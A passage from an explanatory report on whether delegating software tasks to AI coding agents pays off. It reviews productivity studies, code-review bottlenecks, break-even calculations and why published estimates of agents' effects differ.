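The engineer couldn't read all the new code in that time. If the Rust version is about as long as the original, reading it at 500 lines an hour would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. The engineer must therefore rely largely on automatic checks, including Rust's compiler, which rejects many kinds of memory error before a program can run. But if users rely on behaviour that no test covers, the translation can change it without anyone noticing.

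The saving can look very large. Suppose five developers would need a year, or about 10,000 hours in total, to do the translation by hand, and the agent's bill is $100,000. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 670 hours of developer time, or about 7% of the time needed by hand.

But the year would be an estimate, because nobody did the project by hand, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged the same kind of comparison on much smaller tasks. The bill also excludes the supervising engineer's pay. A full comparison would include the hours spent on supervision and review, the work the engineer discarded, and the repairs after release.

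A company's account of a successful rewrite can't show how often such projects succeed, since companies have less reason to publicize the ones they abandon. Even if the new program behaves exactly as the old one did, developers will have to understand the agent's code before they can change it, and the comparison should include that time.

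## What productivity studies show about when delegation pays

Productivity studies measure the combined effect of many decisions to delegate, along with the reviewing, waiting and releasing that follow. Their results range from a 56% cut in the time taken for one programming task to no clear increase in the work whole companies finish. Most of these results are compatible, but few help a developer decide which tasks to delegate.

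### Early experiments with autocomplete

Peng and others (2023) had programmers write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with an AI assistant took 55.8% less time, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). But everyone did the same task, so the experiment couldn't compare different kinds of tasks. The server was also new, so the programmers had no existing code to break.

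Cui, Demirer and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers in their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a random group of their developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across all 4,867 developers, access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, measured in pull requests. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 46%. If developers worked the same hours, 26% more tasks would mean about 21% less time for each.

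The companies randomized access to the assistant by developer rather than by task. Developers with access could use it wherever it seemed helpful, so the 26% figure is an average over tasks where it helped, tasks where it got in the way and tasks where they ignored it. The number of pull requests would also rise if developers split the same work into smaller ones. Choosing the wrong task wastes much more time with an agent than with autocomplete, so the later studies are more relevant to delegation.

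### Code and finished work at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes on GitHub, meetings in Google Calendar and progress on tasks in Jira, which teams use to list and track their work. The data also cover the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

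The firms adopted AI at different times, so those that hadn't yet adopted it show roughly what would have happened without it. Suppose a firm resolves 100 Jira issues a month before adopting agents and 130 afterwards, while firms without agents go from 100 to 120 over the same months. The estimated effect is 10 issues a month rather than 30.

This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying software involves security checks, legal approval and small pilots. These take much longer at some firms than at others, probably for reasons unrelated to growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to adopt agents just before a large project, since the estimated effect would then include code that the project needed anyway. Developers at firms without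 an official tool may also use AI privately, which would make the effect look too small.

The table gives the estimates from the August 2026 version of the paper.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more, not significant | 30% more |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more |
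| Jira issues resolved | Slightly more, not significant | Slightly more, not significant |
| Jira epics resolved (whole projects or features) | Slightly more, not significant | Slightly more, not significant |

Teams resolve a Jira issue once the work is running in the live product, so the last two rows are the closest to finished output. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, well below the 30% rise in code. They also checked whether the issues had grown, which would have hidden a real gain. They used a program to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average did not change.

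A fall in staff could also hide a gain from agents. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The data therefore can't exclude a substantial gain, such as a firm finishing the same work with 10% fewer engineers.

In its account of an earlier version of the paper, Jellyfish suggests that many companies use AI for lower-risk work, such as maintenance and old bug reports, and should try it on more important features. This could be another reason they finish few extra features, but it doesn't explain why the number of resolved issues also barely rose, since a resolved bug report normally counts as a resolved issue. Under the break-even rule, it also makes sense to use agents where a missed failure does little damage.

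### The queue for review

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model of software production, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, which together can create a bottleneck.

A small example separates the two effects. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a week, each review takes half an hour, and reviewers send back 20% of the changes for one revision and a second review. The team needs 60 hours of review. Agents then raise the number of pull requests to 123. If quality stays the same and reviewers still have 60 hours, the team finishes 100 changes and the other 23 wait. If reviewers also have to send back 30%, the team finishes only 92 changes in those hours, fewer than it did before using agents. It would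 need 80 hours of review to finish all 123.

Firms can move people from writing code to reviewing it, and a newer version of the paper suggests that they did. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes that version, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026. It estimates that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and raised review labour by 43.4%. Even so, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer.

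The newer version also reports more finished work, with pull requests up 35.7% and resolved issues up 13.7%, although the increase in issues is borderline significant. That increase is slightly above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. Five more months of data could explain the change, since agents improved and developers had more practice with them, but the set of firms also changed.

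Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption. Woodruff takes this as a sign that slow review works as a safeguard, because reviewers catch the extra faults before customers see them. This seems plausible, though bug reports are a poor measure of serious failures. As Woodruff points out, the paper has no data on outages, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

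Some of the delay may come from new rules rather than worse code. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-written changes caused outages, their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all such code. A junior engineer at another project said only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that this colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the paper. Under that arrangement, even a good change that took an hour to write can wait days for approval.

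The extra reviewing raises the break-even probability only slightly when reviewers have time to spare. Suppose a colleague has to approve every change in the two-hour example, after the developer's own check has removed the failures. If approval takes 20 minutes for a handwritten change and 32 for the agent's, the break-even probability rises from 0.37 to 0.41. But if that colleague is the only person who can approve changes, each minute spent on one holds up the others. Counting a minute of the colleague's time as three of the developer's raises the break-even probability to 0.51. A team with a long review queue should therefore delegate less than a team with reviewers to spare, even if both use the same agent on the same tasks.

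Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found the same strain from the reviewers' side, through 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Reviewers faced more and larger pull requests, and authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. People who used AI to help with reviews didn't report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and those with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try AI review.

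Developers at the company found moving the burden of review to an earlier point in the work among the most useful remedies. An author who checks an agent's change before submitting it spends more time, which raises r in the break-even formula, but saves time for a colleague who has to start by working out what the change is for. Developers also wanted the company to give reviewers more resources and direct reviewers' attention to what matters most.

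Verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks even for a team that builds a coding agent, according to an article from the publisher O'Reilly. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely slowed her team down any more.

### Much more code, a few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap among individual developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their work and Microsoft's private data on Copilot use. They distinguished autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended until they finish.

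The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| Measure of a developer's weekly work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same decline appears within each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% but releases by 10%, and supervised agents raised lines of code by 741% but releases by 20%.

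Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If output from the earlier stage grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, output from the next stage grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The results fit a σ of 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

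In this model, a modest improvement late in the process can increase releases more than a large one at the start, because fewer bottlenecks come after it. But the model keeps human effort at each stage fixed. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data seem to have moved effort towards review, which would let more of the extra code reach release.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, though barely on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of the marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them.

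### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Both studies found that AI increased the amount of code written more than the amount of work finished, but commits rose by 180% in one study and 20% in the other. Several differences in study design contribute to this gap.

| | Chen and Stratton | Demirer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the tool | A firm | A developer |
| Comparison group | Firms that adopted later or not at all, at the same time | Similar developers one year earlier |
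| Work covered | Companies' own projects | Public GitHub projects |
| Finished output | Resolved Jira issues and epics | Software releases |

Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its developers rarely use the tool. Those developers' unchanged output lowers the average, which Chen and Stratton give as a likely reason their estimates are lower than others. Demirer and colleagues measured people who had chosen the tool and left evidence of using it. For Claude Code, the evidence was a file of instructions for the agent in a public project, which casual users are less likely to write.

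Developers also tend to try a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, so the extra work could look like an effect of the tool. To limit this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone from the previous year who had been about as active over the preceding 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. They used the previous year because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two products without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and a software packaging tool, and found very small effects.

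The studies also calculate their averages differently. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the mean change is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. The effects were larger for less active developers, so the 180% describes a typical adopter better than it describes total output.

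The figure for releases covers fewer people than the figure for commits, because a percentage change can't be calculated from a starting value of zero. Of the 17,346 Claude Code users in the commit estimates, only 2,800 had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Part of the drop from commits to releases may therefore come from comparing different people. The release figure also excludes anyone who published their first release after getting an agent, and the tool may have made the greatest difference for them.

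### Testing and review by 669 developers

A developer who relies on an agent might also test and review less carefully, which would let more failures through. Awan (2026) looked for this in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* by comparing the habits of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted agents. The control group was 228 developers on projects with no agent activity.

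Coding effort stayed stable, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. The only large change was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Awan treats this as better documentation, but agents can write long descriptions without any effort from the developer, and a longer description isn't necessarily more useful to a reviewer.

Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both the projects that adopted agents and the control projects, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends rather than to adopting agents. AI may still have contributed, because developers in the control projects may have used it without leaving a trace. If AI made reviews less careful in both groups, comparing them would hide the effect. Untraced AI use is also why Demirer and colleagues looked for matches in an earlier year.

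The faster reviews in Awan's data and the slower reviews in Chen and Stratton's can both be real. Awan studied public projects, where nobody may be responsible for a change once it's merged, whereas firms can lose customers and can order senior staff to check AI-written code. The difference matters for delegation because the chance that review catches a failure, d in the earlier formula, depends on where the change is submitted. In the two-hour example, if that chance falls from 80% to 60%, the break-even probability rises from 0.58 to 0.69.

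### One agent, seven measured effects

Studies can report very different benefits from the same agent because they are designed to answer different questions. In the earlier mixture of two-hour tasks, half are easy for the agent (a 0.9 chance of success) and half are hard (0.1). Suppose the developer can tell which are which. Productivity studies seldom count the cost of running the agent, and without that cost, delegating takes an average of 43.5 minutes for an easy task and 151.5 minutes for a hard one.

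| What a study measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Time per task when researchers have the agent try every task | 19% less |
| Time per task when the developer chooses what to delegate | 32% less |
| Time for delegated tasks compared with tasks done by hand | 64% less |
| Tasks completed per week when the developer chooses what to delegate | 47% more |
| Tasks completed per week when the developer takes on only easy tasks | 176% more |
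| Tasks completed by a firm where half the developers use the agent and choose well | 23% more |
| Tasks finished by the same firm if reviewers can handle only 10% more | 10% more |

When developers choose which tasks to delegate, the measured time saving rises from 19% to 64%, although the agent is equally good in each row. The comparison in the third row is the most misleading. If only a fifth of the tasks were easy, delegated tasks would still take 64% less time than those done by hand, but a developer who therefore delegated everything would be 8% slower than one who never used the agent.

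Stories about agents have the same bias. Demirer told MIT Sloan about hearing that developers could "do in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". Such tasks exist, but people remember them and talk about them because they went so well.

Peng's experiment, which used a single task that suited the tool, is closest to the first row. METR's first trial assigned tasks at random but let developers decide how to use AI on them, so it resembles the second row, except that the developers chose poorly instead of perfectly. Cui and colleagues counted tasks, as in the fourth row. The developers that Demirer and colleagues followed could also change the kind of work they did, as in the fifth row. Chen and Stratton's results for whole firms belong with the last two rows.

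Results like those in the last two rows would be most useful to a manager deciding whether to buy an agent for a whole company. A developer deciding whether to delegate one task needs the separate figures for the two kinds of task, 43.5 and 151.5 minutes, but none of the company studies breaks its results down by how likely the agent seemed beforehand to complete the task. An experiment could provide that breakdown by asking developers to estimate the agent's chance of success on each task, then deciding at random whether the agent gets it.

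The results also come from tools of different ages. Autocomplete dates from 2022, and the developers that Demirer and colleagues followed had all adopted their tools by December 2025. Even the newer version of Chen and Stratton's paper stops in August 2026. Stronger agents should make some hard tasks easy, and an agent that leaves less for reviewers to correct would raise finished output even if it wrote no more code. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated two versions of the next five years. In the simulations, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding.
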